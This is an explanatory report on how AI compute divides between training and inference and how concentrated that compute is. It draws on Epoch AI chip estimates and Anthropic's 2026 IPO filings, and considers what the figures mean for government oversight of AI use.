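# How much AI compute goes to inference, and how few companies run it

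## What counts as inference, and why its share matters for oversight

Inference means running a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model to produce output, such as a chatbot's answer, a piece of computer code or a label for an image. Training builds the model beforehand. Both use the same kinds of specialised chip, often in the same buildings, so a company with a limited stock of chips has to split it between the two. The share that goes to inference, and the number of companies that run it, affect whether governments could monitor dangerous uses of AI by dealing with a few firms.

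### What a chip does in training and in inference

A language model consists of parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers set during training. An AI chip is a processor that does very large amounts of arithmetic in parallel. One chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. Engineers measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication.

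Models take in text as tokens, small units that may be a whole word or part of one. They also take in code and images as tokens. Sellers meter usage in tokens, and many customers of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pay by the token, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026).

When somebody sends a request, the chip combines its tokens with the parameters in a long chain of multiplications, and the end product is a prediction of the next token. The chip adds that token to the text and goes through the chain again for the one after it, until the reply is complete. The parameters do not change. For a model that uses all of its N parameters on every token, the standard estimate is 2N operations per token, and *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a paper on reasoning models, applies it to the tokens of the question and of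 the answer alike. Take a model with 100 billion parameters, a question of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500. The request needs 2 × 100 billion × 1,500 operations, or 300 trillion. (Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those N is the fraction in use.)

Training begins with the same forward pass, but on text where the next token is already known. The chip compares the prediction with the real token, then runs a backward pass through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly. The backward pass is the main reason that training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference, the ratio given in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*.

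A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference on every request, so the cost of running a model rises with the number of users and the length of their exchanges. Epoch AI's example compared a training run of about 10 trillion tokens with OpenAI's output at the time, which Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, put at about 100 billion tokens a day. If a training token costs three times as much as an inference token, the run cost as much as generating 30 trillion tokens, which would have taken OpenAI 300 days, or 30 days with ten times the traffic. Both token counts are old, and Epoch AI calls the comparison naive, but inference costs still grow with use. Developers also pay for training repeatedly, because they go straight on to train the next model.

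### Where the line blurs

Development compute is everything a developer uses to build models, including experiments, trial runs, data generation, models that are never released, and the final training run that produces the released model. Company accounts put it under research and development (R&D). The final run is a small part of it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Some of the remaining R&D compute is plainly used for inference.

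Reinforcement learning is the main case in which training includes inference. In ordinary pre-training, the chips make forward and backward passes over a fixed body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates many attempts at a problem, a checking step scores them, and training then shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. After each shift, the old attempts are out of date and the model has to generate new ones. According to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), this generation runs on the same inference software that companies use for their customers. In that paper's own tests, it was the largest phase of a training step, taking 49% of the time on an ordinary workload and 58% when the model reasoned at greater length.

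Generation's share of reinforcement-learning time rises quickly as answers get longer. In *History Rhymes* (2025), generation took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers could run to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% when the limit was 32,000 or higher. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a small project on reasoning in Cantonese, generation took 37% of the time for one model and 23% for a larger one in the first reinforcement stage. In the second stage, which had much longer chains of reasoning, it took 81% and 87%. The second stage used 1,697 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), against 327 for the project's other training stages combined. These figures exclude the pre-training of the models the project built on, which would have taken far more GPU-hours.

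These are shares of time, which can differ from shares of operations. In *History Rhymes*, chips that finished early sat idle until the longest answer in the batch was complete, so generation can take nine-tenths of a step's time but account for a much smaller share of its operations. It is also uncertain how closely the largest developers' runs resemble any of these.

Synthetic data is a simpler case. A developer has one model write text, such as worked solutions, and then trains another model on it. Running the first model is physically inference, but Denain and Wu count it as R&D.

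Developers also run inference internally, for their own staff and for their own agents, which are programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that in the company's filing for a stock-market listing, the cost of revenue covers running Claude for paying customers, while R&D covers training, research and any internal use. If a programmer at a bank asks Claude to fix a bug, the compute counts toward the cost of revenue, but if a programmer at Anthropic asks for the same thing, it counts toward R&D. Both requests may well run on the same chips, because Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

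Serving means inference for users outside the company that runs the model, and it should include people who pay nothing. Tom's Hardware lists free access to Claude separately from the cost of revenue, so even serving, the narrowest definition of inference, spans more than one line in the accounts. A broader definition adds internal use and the generation done during training, which are even harder to isolate because the R&D figure combines them with the training itself.

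### Five units and five different shares

Inference's share of compute can also vary greatly depending on whether analysts measure it in chips, power, money, tokens or operations. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, in arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. The number of bits matters because chips work faster on less precise numbers. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the speed.

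Suppose a developer rents 100 chips. Sixty are older chips that serve customers. Each of them counts as 1 H100e, draws 1 kilowatt and rents for $2 an hour. The other 40 are newer chips that do nothing but training, and each counts as 2.5 H100e, draws 1.5 kilowatts and rents for $4 an hour. The serving chips reach 10% of their peak speed and the training chips 30%. Customers use a model with 100 billion parameters, while the training run is for one with 400 billion. If 1 H100e can do 2,000 trillion operations a second at its peak, an hour at this company looks like this:

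| Unit | Serving | Training | Serving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (H100e) | 60 | 100 | 38% |
| Power (kilowatts) | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Money (dollars) | 120 | 160 | 43% |
| Operations (billion billion) | 43 | 216 | 17% |
| Tokens (million) | 216 | 90 | 71% |

Each row measures the same company in a different unit. The newer chips deliver more speed per watt and per dollar, so training's share is larger in H100e than in power or money. Inference's share of operations is low because of its lower utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. A chip writing a reply produces tokens one after another and spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, while training processes long stretches of text at once and keeps the arithmetic units busier. Inference's share of tokens is high because each served token here comes from a model a quarter of the size and needs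 no backward pass.

Denain and Wu use a formula that links operations to money:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is measured per second, which is why the 3,600 appears. With utilisation at 10% instead of 30%, the same operations cost three times as much. Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% for pre-training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, but their appendix gives 1–10% for the latter, which shows how little anyone outside the companies knows about utilisation. A busy quarter can also raise inference's share of Anthropic's spending by more than its share of chips, because Anthropic pays more per unit for the short-term capacity it buys when demand exceeds its long-term contracts, as Tom's Hardware notes.

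Estimates of how fast compute is growing depend on the unit used. OpenAI's disclosed power capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, a rise of nine or ten times. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this capacity into H100 equivalents (H100e) and finds a rise of about 17 times, since newer chips do more per watt. H100e measures peak speed, but memory and the links between chips can matter more for inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year by an index that includes those factors, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times.

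The choice of definition can change inference's share as much as the choice of unit. If the invented company's training is reinforcement learning, and its 40 newer chips spend half their time generating attempts at tasks, then inference in the broad sense takes 110 of the 160 H100e, or 69%, compared with 38% for serving alone. A published percentage is nearly useless for comparison without its unit and definition.

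### Four roles in one request

Up to four companies can be involved in producing a single reply: the developer that trained the model, the API provider that sells access to it over the internet, the cloud host that operates the machines, and the owner of the chips. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another.

Google can fill all four roles for its Gemini models, but OpenAI and Anthropic cannot because they own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI, they rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. When a customer buys Claude directly from Anthropic, Anthropic is both the developer and the API provider, while the host may be Amazon or Google. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company's own service, that company is the API provider and usually the host too. The Hindustan Times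 notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power to Anthropic, resell Claude and compete with Anthropic.

The chips may belong to yet another company. Anthropic's filing includes five-year equipment leases with Broadcom, at a rent of about $161 billion, for capacity on Google-designed chips. Anthropic is also renting Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, which trains rival models. Lambda, another supplier, is itself due to lease the facility for much of the capacity it has promised. When a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, the developer may have no part in handling a request.

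Any count of the companies that run inference has to specify whether it counts developers or hosts. The same requests may involve a small group of developers and a rather different small group of hosts, and what a company can observe or refuse depends on its role.

### Why oversight began with compute, and with training

Policymakers took an interest in compute because it is physical and hard to hide. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes it as quantifiable, detectable and excludable (a supplier can refuse to provide it), with a concentrated supply chain. The early rules applied to training runs. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports above 10^26. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes current compute governance as "a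 governance of training".

Such thresholds work as long as training compute is a fair proxy for what a model can do, and running a model for longer weakens that proxy. Many models do better on hard problems if they reason at length, or if they make dozens of attempts and keep the best. *Beyond Training* notes that this sometimes takes an amount of compute comparable to a small training run. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a model below a threshold might in this way match models above it. The main reason for doubt, which he also gave, is that many of the techniques plateau. A model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, might be unable to use most of the extra compute if given 100,000 times the usual amount for inference. But plateaus have moved as methods improved, so it seems unwise to base a policy on them staying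 where they are. *Beyond Training* finds a moderate view emerging in the literature, that training thresholds remain useful as a first screen but are not enough on their own.

Adding inference to the threshold is difficult because nobody knows, when a training run ends, how much compute users will later use on a single problem. The developer can total only the training compute at that point.

Where the extra inference happens matters for oversight, and Ord (2025) builds his later analysis on this point in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. If it goes into training inside the laboratory, it stays with the companies that the training rules already targeted, and a regulator could in principle count it as part of development. If it goes into deployment, control passes to whoever runs the model, which could be an API provider, a cloud host or a person with their own machines. A training run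 is one long job by a known company, whereas deployment consists of an enormous number of short jobs for different people, almost all of them harmless. To find the few harmful ones, a regulator needs some company that is able to notice them.

A high inference share doesn't determine whether oversight is feasible. Inference could take most of the world's AI compute and still be run by so few companies that oversight is practical. Even if a few companies ran 95% of it, the remaining 5% could be more than enough capacity for somebody with a harmful purpose.

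## Counting the world's AI chips and who uses them

Estimating inference's share of AI compute requires a total, but nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips. The fullest public estimates come from Epoch AI, which adds up chipmakers' sales, allows for the delay before buyers switch the chips on, converts everything to H100e, and then works out who owns the chips and who uses them. It has to count owners and users separately because some of the biggest owners rent much of their capacity to other companies.

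### Adding up chip sales

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a public database of chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which supply most of the world's AI compute. Nvidia, the largest seller, rarely discloses how many chips it has shipped, so Epoch AI estimates the number from Nvidia's revenue. It starts with the quarterly revenue Nvidia reports for data-centre computing products and subtracts the 1–5% that probably comes from software and cloud services. It then uses remarks from Nvidia's earnings calls to split the rest between chip models, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price.

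Estimates of how many chips Nvidia has sold depend heavily on the assumed price per chip. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI puts Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, which implies 5 million chips at $25,000 each but only 4.2 million at $30,000. Using prices nearer $30,000 for most years, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.3 million Hopper chips up to October 2025, close to Huang's number. For the next generation, Blackwell, Epoch AI estimates 2.54 million chips compared with Huang's 3 million, and it has not resolved the difference.

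Epoch AI uses other methods to count the other makers' chips. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's earnings statements and divides it by a price per chip, which it calculates from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon's Trainium chips it relies mainly on one disclosure by Amazon, and for Huawei's chips it relies on outside analysts. It is least confident about Amazon. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals (the range it thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true number) extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the median.

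Epoch AI then converts the counts to H100e by comparing each chip's peak speed with the H100's, which it takes as 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e and Amazon's Trainium2 as 0.66. The H20, which Nvidia slowed down so that it could sell it in China, counts as only 0.15. Raw chip counts can mislead because they ignore these differences. For example, Epoch AI estimates that in the first quarter of 2024 Google received about 416,000 of its TPU v5e chips while Nvidia sold about 551,000 H100s and H200s. The Google chips came to only 83,000 H100e.

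By the end of 2025, the total sold had reached about 20 million H100e. Epoch AI does not subtract chips that owners have retired, but this probably makes little difference, since most of the total was sold in the last two years.

### The delay between sale and operation

Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver the hardware, but the buyer may be a server assembler with weeks of work still to do. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it was down to "within weeks". Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) accounts for the delay by using an earlier sales total. With a lag of one quarter, the chips operating at the end of 2025 are those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. With a lag of two quarters, the total falls to about 12 million, because buyers were taking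 delivery of roughly 4 million H100e a quarter.

Assuming the same lag for every chip is a simplification. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest start work immediately. If the stock tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100e, 11.1 million would be operating in that case, compared with 6.7 million under a uniform one-year delay. Delays also cluster in certain periods. Early in 2025, overheating racks held up many of Nvidia's new Blackwell systems for months after cloud companies had received them.

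Epoch AI takes the 20.2 million H100e sold through December 2025 as the stock operating on 31 March 2026, a lag of one quarter. Projecting sales forward gives an estimate for later dates. According to Epoch AI, the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or about 26% a quarter. Starting from 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, sales would be about 5.0, 6.3 and 7.9 million in the first three quarters of 2026. The total sold by the end of September would then be 39 million, with 31 million operating after the same lag. The only recent shipment figure is consistent with this projection. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which would be a quarter of projected sales. But the 31 million is an extrapolation, and growth may be slowing, though the signs Epoch AI sees of this are not statistically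 significant.

Nobody can yet check the worldwide total of AI chips by counting them at the sites where they are installed. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permits to track 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

### Who owns the chips

Google owns more AI compute than any other company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates its holdings at around 5 million H100e, about 25% of the world total. Almost 4 million of that is TPUs. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Meta had roughly a tenth of the total, so Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had about 35% between them. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. Everyone else, including SpaceX and specialist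 clouds such as CoreWeave, held a little under a quarter.

OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear on such a list because they rent nearly all their capacity. OpenAI's main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic's were Amazon and Google in 2025, and it added CoreWeave and SpaceX in 2026. Both developers may come to rely less on the hyperscalers. Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone on more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for the two developers by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

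### From gigawatts to chips

Epoch AI estimates how much compute each of five large developers had available for research, training and inference. OpenAI's is the easiest to estimate because the company has published figures for its power capacity. Epoch AI interprets these figures as IT power, the peak draw of the computing equipment alone. It says cooling and other overheads add another 20–50% for the whole site.

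The conversion depends on which chips were drawing the power. An H100 in a typical server draws 1,275 watts, including its share of the server. Epoch AI adds 14% for other equipment, bringing the total to 1,453 watts, so one megawatt runs about 690 H100s. A Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 system draws 2,090 watts on the same basis but counts as 2.53 H100e, so one megawatt runs about 1,210 H100e. Epoch AI doesn't know exactly which chips OpenAI rents, so it assumes that each year's new capacity had the same mix as Nvidia's sales that year, after allowing for the lag. It assumes this because OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia chips and rents them on multi-year contracts.

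| End of year | OpenAI's disclosed power (GW) | Estimated H100e | H100e per megawatt added that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 520 (whole fleet) |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 710 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 1,040 |

The last column is simple division. The 2023 figure is lower because the fleet still included A100s, the generation before the H100. The capacity OpenAI added in 2024 appears to be H100s, and more than half of the power it added in 2025 would have gone to Blackwell chips. These chip mixes all follow from the assumption about Nvidia's sales mix, so they aren't evidence of what OpenAI rented.

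The estimate is uncertain partly because OpenAI rounded its figures to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts, an error of up to 25% on the 2023 number but less than 3% on the 2025 one. Epoch AI also sees a 10% chance that OpenAI meant the power of whole data centres. The 2025 total would then fall to just over 1 million H100e, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low. After all the adjustments, its 90% interval for 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e.

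OpenAI's spending can be used to check the estimate based on power. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. At an illustrative price of $2 per H100e-hour, $16.3 billion pays for about 930,000 H100e running all year. But the fleet more than quadrupled during the year, so the number in December must have been much higher than this average. Epoch AI fits a growth curve through the two annual totals to estimate the annual rate of spending at the end of 2025, then divides by the price of an H100e-hour and the 8,760 hours in a year. This gives 1.64 million H100e, compared with 1.74 million from the power-based estimate.

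The two methods agree less closely for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 and 384,000, although their intervals overlap. Both probably leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, so their agreement isn't evidence that those chips are few. Nvidia's annual report gives some further support by mentioning an "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, whose purchases through cloud companies produced a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is about 13% of the 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold by then.

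### The other four developers

The evidence for the other developers is weaker, and for Google DeepMind and Meta it includes a good deal of guesswork.

| Developer | Median, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Power disclosed by the company |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and an assumed share of them |
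| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Power estimate in a competitor's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and an assumed share of them |
| SpaceXAI | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | Chips at two known sites |

Epoch AI bases its estimate for Anthropic on a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, so it allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It assumes that about half of the power went to Trainium2 chips, which give 754 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia and Google chips, which give 977. The average is 865 H100e per megawatt, which over 1,377 megawatts comes to 1.19 million H100e. Raising Trainium2's assumed share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

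Anthropic's spending matches the memo less closely. It reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's bill, but the memo put its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and capacity that arrived late in the year could each explain part of the difference. The chips that Epoch AI can locate give some support to the memo's higher figure. About 470,000 H100e were at Project Rainier, the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, and another 200,000 were at a Mississippi site that Anthropic probably also uses. Anthropic also rents Nvidia and Google chips.

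For Google DeepMind, the uncertainty is how Google divides its chips. Google owned about 5.0 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 69% of it, or 3.4 million, was operating. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents out chips and also sells businesses access to Google's Gemini models. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models and research use 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which comes to 46% of the operating total, or 1.58 million H100e.

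Those two percentages have ranges of 20–61% and 40–81%. The first is based on a comparison with competitors. Epoch AI thinks that businesses' use of Gemini took less compute than OpenAI's or Anthropic's inference, so probably under 1 million H100e, or less than half of what Google Cloud had. Part of the evidence for the second is that Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $16.8 billion in 2025 for an expense line that is mostly shared AI research, not far below OpenAI's $19 billion of R&D. The industry research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training takes about 40% of Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with Google's 50% for Cloud, because DeepMind's consumer products also need compute, as do Google's advertising, search and translation systems.

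About 1.7 million of Meta's 2.3 million H100e were operating, but many of them ran recommender systems, which choose the posts and adverts people see on Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI attributes about half to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's frontier AI division, with a "pretty rough" range of a third to four-fifths. It also adds about 91,000 H100e of rented capacity.

SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the AI laboratory of SpaceX, has the narrowest interval. Most of its chips are in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and SpaceX has published details of both. Epoch AI counts 554,000 H100e there and about 61,000 elsewhere, and puts the chance that some of a further 278,000 had come online by December at one in three. When it launched these estimates, Epoch AI gave a slightly lower median of 615,000.

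### The five developers' share of the world's compute

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Adding the intervals would exaggerate the uncertainty, since all five estimates are unlikely to be too high at once. If the errors are independent, the total is probably between about 5.2 and 7.5 million.

The five developers' 6.1 million H100e are 38% of the 16 million operating worldwide, assuming a one-quarter lag for installation. A two-quarter lag lowers the world total to 12 million. It also lowers the developers' total, because Epoch AI started from the chips Google and Meta own and reduced them to allow for installation delays. About 55% of Google's chips and 62% of Meta's would then be operating, and the five developers would have about 5.7 million H100e, or 47% of the world's. On present evidence, they had between a third and a half of the world's operating AI compute at the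 end of 2025.

The other half or more goes to a mixture of uses. Epoch AI lists several likely ones, including smaller developers, people running open-weight models, recommender systems, image and video generation, biology and robotics. A regulator who dealt only with the five developers would miss all of this compute, though much of it has little to do with the most capable language models.

Cloud companies also use chips to sell other developers' models, and Epoch AI's figures include this compute for Anthropic but probably not for OpenAI. Anthropic pays for the compute that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to sell Claude, about 10% of its total in 2025, so its 1.19 million H100e includes those chips. OpenAI did not pay for the compute that Microsoft used to sell OpenAI's models, so its 1.74 million H100e probably excludes it. Epoch AI thinks this compute could be as much as a quarter of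 OpenAI's own fleet, or about 435,000 H100e, and has mentioned half as an upper limit. It estimates that counting all the compute clouds use in this way could add up to 5 percentage points to the developers' share. Whether to count it depends on the question, because OpenAI earned revenue from those chips but could not move them to research.

### Developers renting from their rivals

The table describes December 2025, and developers have since begun renting large amounts of capacity from each other. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 280,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX then agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October for $920 million a month, and some capacity to the start-up Reflection AI for $150 million. By mid-2026 the two Colossus sites held about 1.4 million H100e, of which SpaceXAI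 could still use about 1.1 million. Google's chips will come out of that 1.1 million, although Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to grow.

Google, the largest owner of AI compute, now rents compute to Anthropic and rents it from SpaceX. It has also signed a deal to supply Meta, which has similar contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius. SpaceX owns Colossus 1 and Anthropic uses it, so a count by owner would credit it to a different company than a count by user.

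These contracts also make spending a worse guide to chip numbers. If Google's 110,000 chips are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, they amount to about 280,000 H100e, and Google is paying about $4.50 per H100e-hour, compared with $1.30–1.60 for long contracts in August 2025. Dividing Google's $920 million a month by $1.50 an hour would give 840,000 H100e, three times the 280,000 estimate. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is also paying a large premium for Colossus, so an estimate of Anthropic's 2026 fleet based on its total spending would need to price that contract separately.

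## Dividing one developer's compute from its accounts

An estimate in H100e gives the size of a developer's fleet, but not how the developer divides it between customers and research. Analysts look for that split in company accounts, because a business reports the cost of what it sells separately from the cost of developing new products. Few AI developers publish accounts. The best are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October before selling shares to the public. OpenAI's accounts have become public only through the press.

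The estimate takes four steps:

1. Find the total compute bill for all purposes, including research.
2. Find the cost of revenue, which is what the company spends on supplying paying customers, and divide it by the total.
3. Find where the company books the inference that no customer pays for, which means inference for free users and for its own staff.
4. Give the result as a range, and state which kinds of inference it covers.

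Step 2 gives an upper limit on paid serving, because cost of revenue usually includes non-compute items such as customer support and card-payment fees.

### Anthropic's first half of 2026

Anthropic reports a single figure for compute and infrastructure across all its work. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists fees to cloud companies, data-centre rent, equipment leases and energy among the company's computing costs. In the first half of 2026, its compute and infrastructure spending was $8.95 billion and its cost of revenue was $2.38 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. Paid serving therefore took at most 27% (2.38 ÷ 8.95) of Anthropic's compute spending.

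The true share is probably a little lower, because cost of revenue also includes support, payment fees and the like. Even if these made up a quarter of it, which seems a lot for a company whose main expense is computing, paid serving would still be 20% of the total. Including free users raises the share. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, which would bring all serving to $3.02 billion, or 34%. So Anthropic spent between a fifth and a third of its compute budget on serving people outside the company.

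The share was much higher a year earlier. In the first half of 2025, the cost of revenue was $1.02 billion of a $2.33 billion compute bill, so inference made up at most 44%, or 49% with the upper estimate for free users. Over the next year, serving costs grew 2.3 times, while the total compute bill grew 3.8 times and R&D compute about five times.

Serving's share fell even though revenue grew 14 times over the same year. Revenue per dollar of serving cost rose from $1.14 in the first half of 2025 to $6.84 in the first half of 2026. Part of this rise must come from efficiency, since software and newer chips have made each token cheaper to produce. A shift towards customers who pay more per token could also have contributed.

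Scarcity is another part of the explanation. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) quotes the amended filing, in which Anthropic has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand from customers than it could meet. The 27% is therefore the share that Anthropic allotted to customers, who would have used more. If the company had served 50% more demand from the same chips, the cost of revenue would have been $3.57 billion and the ceiling 40%, with no change in the total bill.

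The total also responds slowly to demand. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and records the expense as the capacity becomes available, whether or not customers use it. When a large order arrives, compute expense for that half-year rises and, all else equal, the share spent on serving falls.

Anthropic does not disclose how it splits its compute bill between serving and research, which may be the most serious gap in the accounts. Suppose a group of its chips serves customers during the working day and runs experiments at night. The company could assign serving the cost of only the hours customers used, or the cost of the whole day, on the grounds that it had to rent the chips to cover the daytime peak. Both rules are defensible, but the serving share might be half as large under the first. Outsiders can only watch for sudden jumps in the share that might come from a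 change of rule.

### Free users and internal use

The three main cost lines in the prospectus are cost of revenue, R&D, and sales and marketing. Tom's Hardware reports that all three include compute. Since paid serving and internal use belong to the other two lines, the compute in sales and marketing is most likely free access, which a company can treat as a way to win paying customers.

The growth figures in Tom's Hardware fit this reading. It reports that sales and marketing rose 16-fold in a year. Its margins imply that partner fees and marketing alone rose 27-fold, from about $116 million in the first half of 2025 to $3.1 billion in the first half of 2026. Adding its estimates for free access, $119 million and $640 million, gives totals of $235 million and $3.74 billion, a 16-fold rise. The match confirms only that Tom's Hardware counted free access in sales and marketing, and doesn't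 verify the $640 million, which is an upper estimate.

Internal use is harder to estimate because the R&D figure also includes training and experiments. Tom's Hardware puts R&D compute at $5.93 billion or more in the first half of 2026.

For inference of every kind to take half of Anthropic's compute, about a quarter of its R&D compute would have to be inference. Half the compute bill is $4.47 billion. Paid serving and free access account for up to $3.02 billion of that, so at least $1.45 billion would have to come from R&D. If free access cost almost nothing, the required share of R&D compute would rise to about a third.

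It is quite possible that inference makes up a quarter or a third of R&D compute. In the published tests of reinforcement learning, generating answers took from 23% to more than 95% of the time of a training step. If Anthropic spends a large part of its R&D compute on reinforcement learning, generation could reach that threshold even without counting the company's own agents. Inference may well account for most of what Anthropic's chips do, even though serving takes no more than about a third of the money.

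The relevant share depends on who the regulator is worried about. A regulator concerned with misuse by outsiders would want the 20–34%, including free users, because anonymous free users can misuse a model too. One concerned with what a developer does with its most capable models before release would need the internal figure, which is not in the accounts.

### The third quarter

Anthropic added its third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November. Revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion, but an operating profit of $974 million turned into an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Sacra's *Anthropic* reports that compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half.

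Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute in the second quarter, so its revenue of $11.56 billion implies a compute bill of $5.56 billion. Compute spending therefore rose 78% in a quarter when revenue rose 47%. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches donations and $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute.

The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) describes the $5.0 billion as additional computing costs. It cannot all be additional to the second quarter's $5.56 billion, because the total would be $10.56 billion and the actual bill was $9.86 billion. Unless spending under the long contracts fell, which is unlikely while new capacity was arriving, Anthropic was already buying at least $700 million of short-term compute in the second quarter.

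The $9.86 billion is not enough to calculate a serving share, because step 2 also requires the cost of revenue for the same three months. Sacra gives revenue as 1.72 times compute spending, down from 2.08, and warns that this ratio is not a gross margin. The ratio implies that compute spending was 58% of revenue, but that spending covers research as well as serving customers.

The total allows two scenarios. If the cost of revenue stayed at the first half's 14.6 cents per dollar of revenue, it was about $2.5 billion, and paid serving took at most 25% of compute spending. If Anthropic instead bought all the short-term capacity for customers and used no other capacity to serve them, the share was 51%. Since Anthropic buys short-term capacity to meet excess demand, some increase over the first half is likely. The cost of revenue in the nine-month accounts would settle the question.

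Even if serving's 51% share of spending were confirmed, it would overstate serving's share of the chips. Suppose short-term capacity costs twice as much per chip as long-term capacity. The $5.0 billion spent on serving would then rent as many chips as $2.5 billion would under a long-term contract, while the other $4.86 billion would rent chips at the long-term price. Serving would have 51% of the spending but only 34% of the chips. Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near future, so this gap will probably widen.

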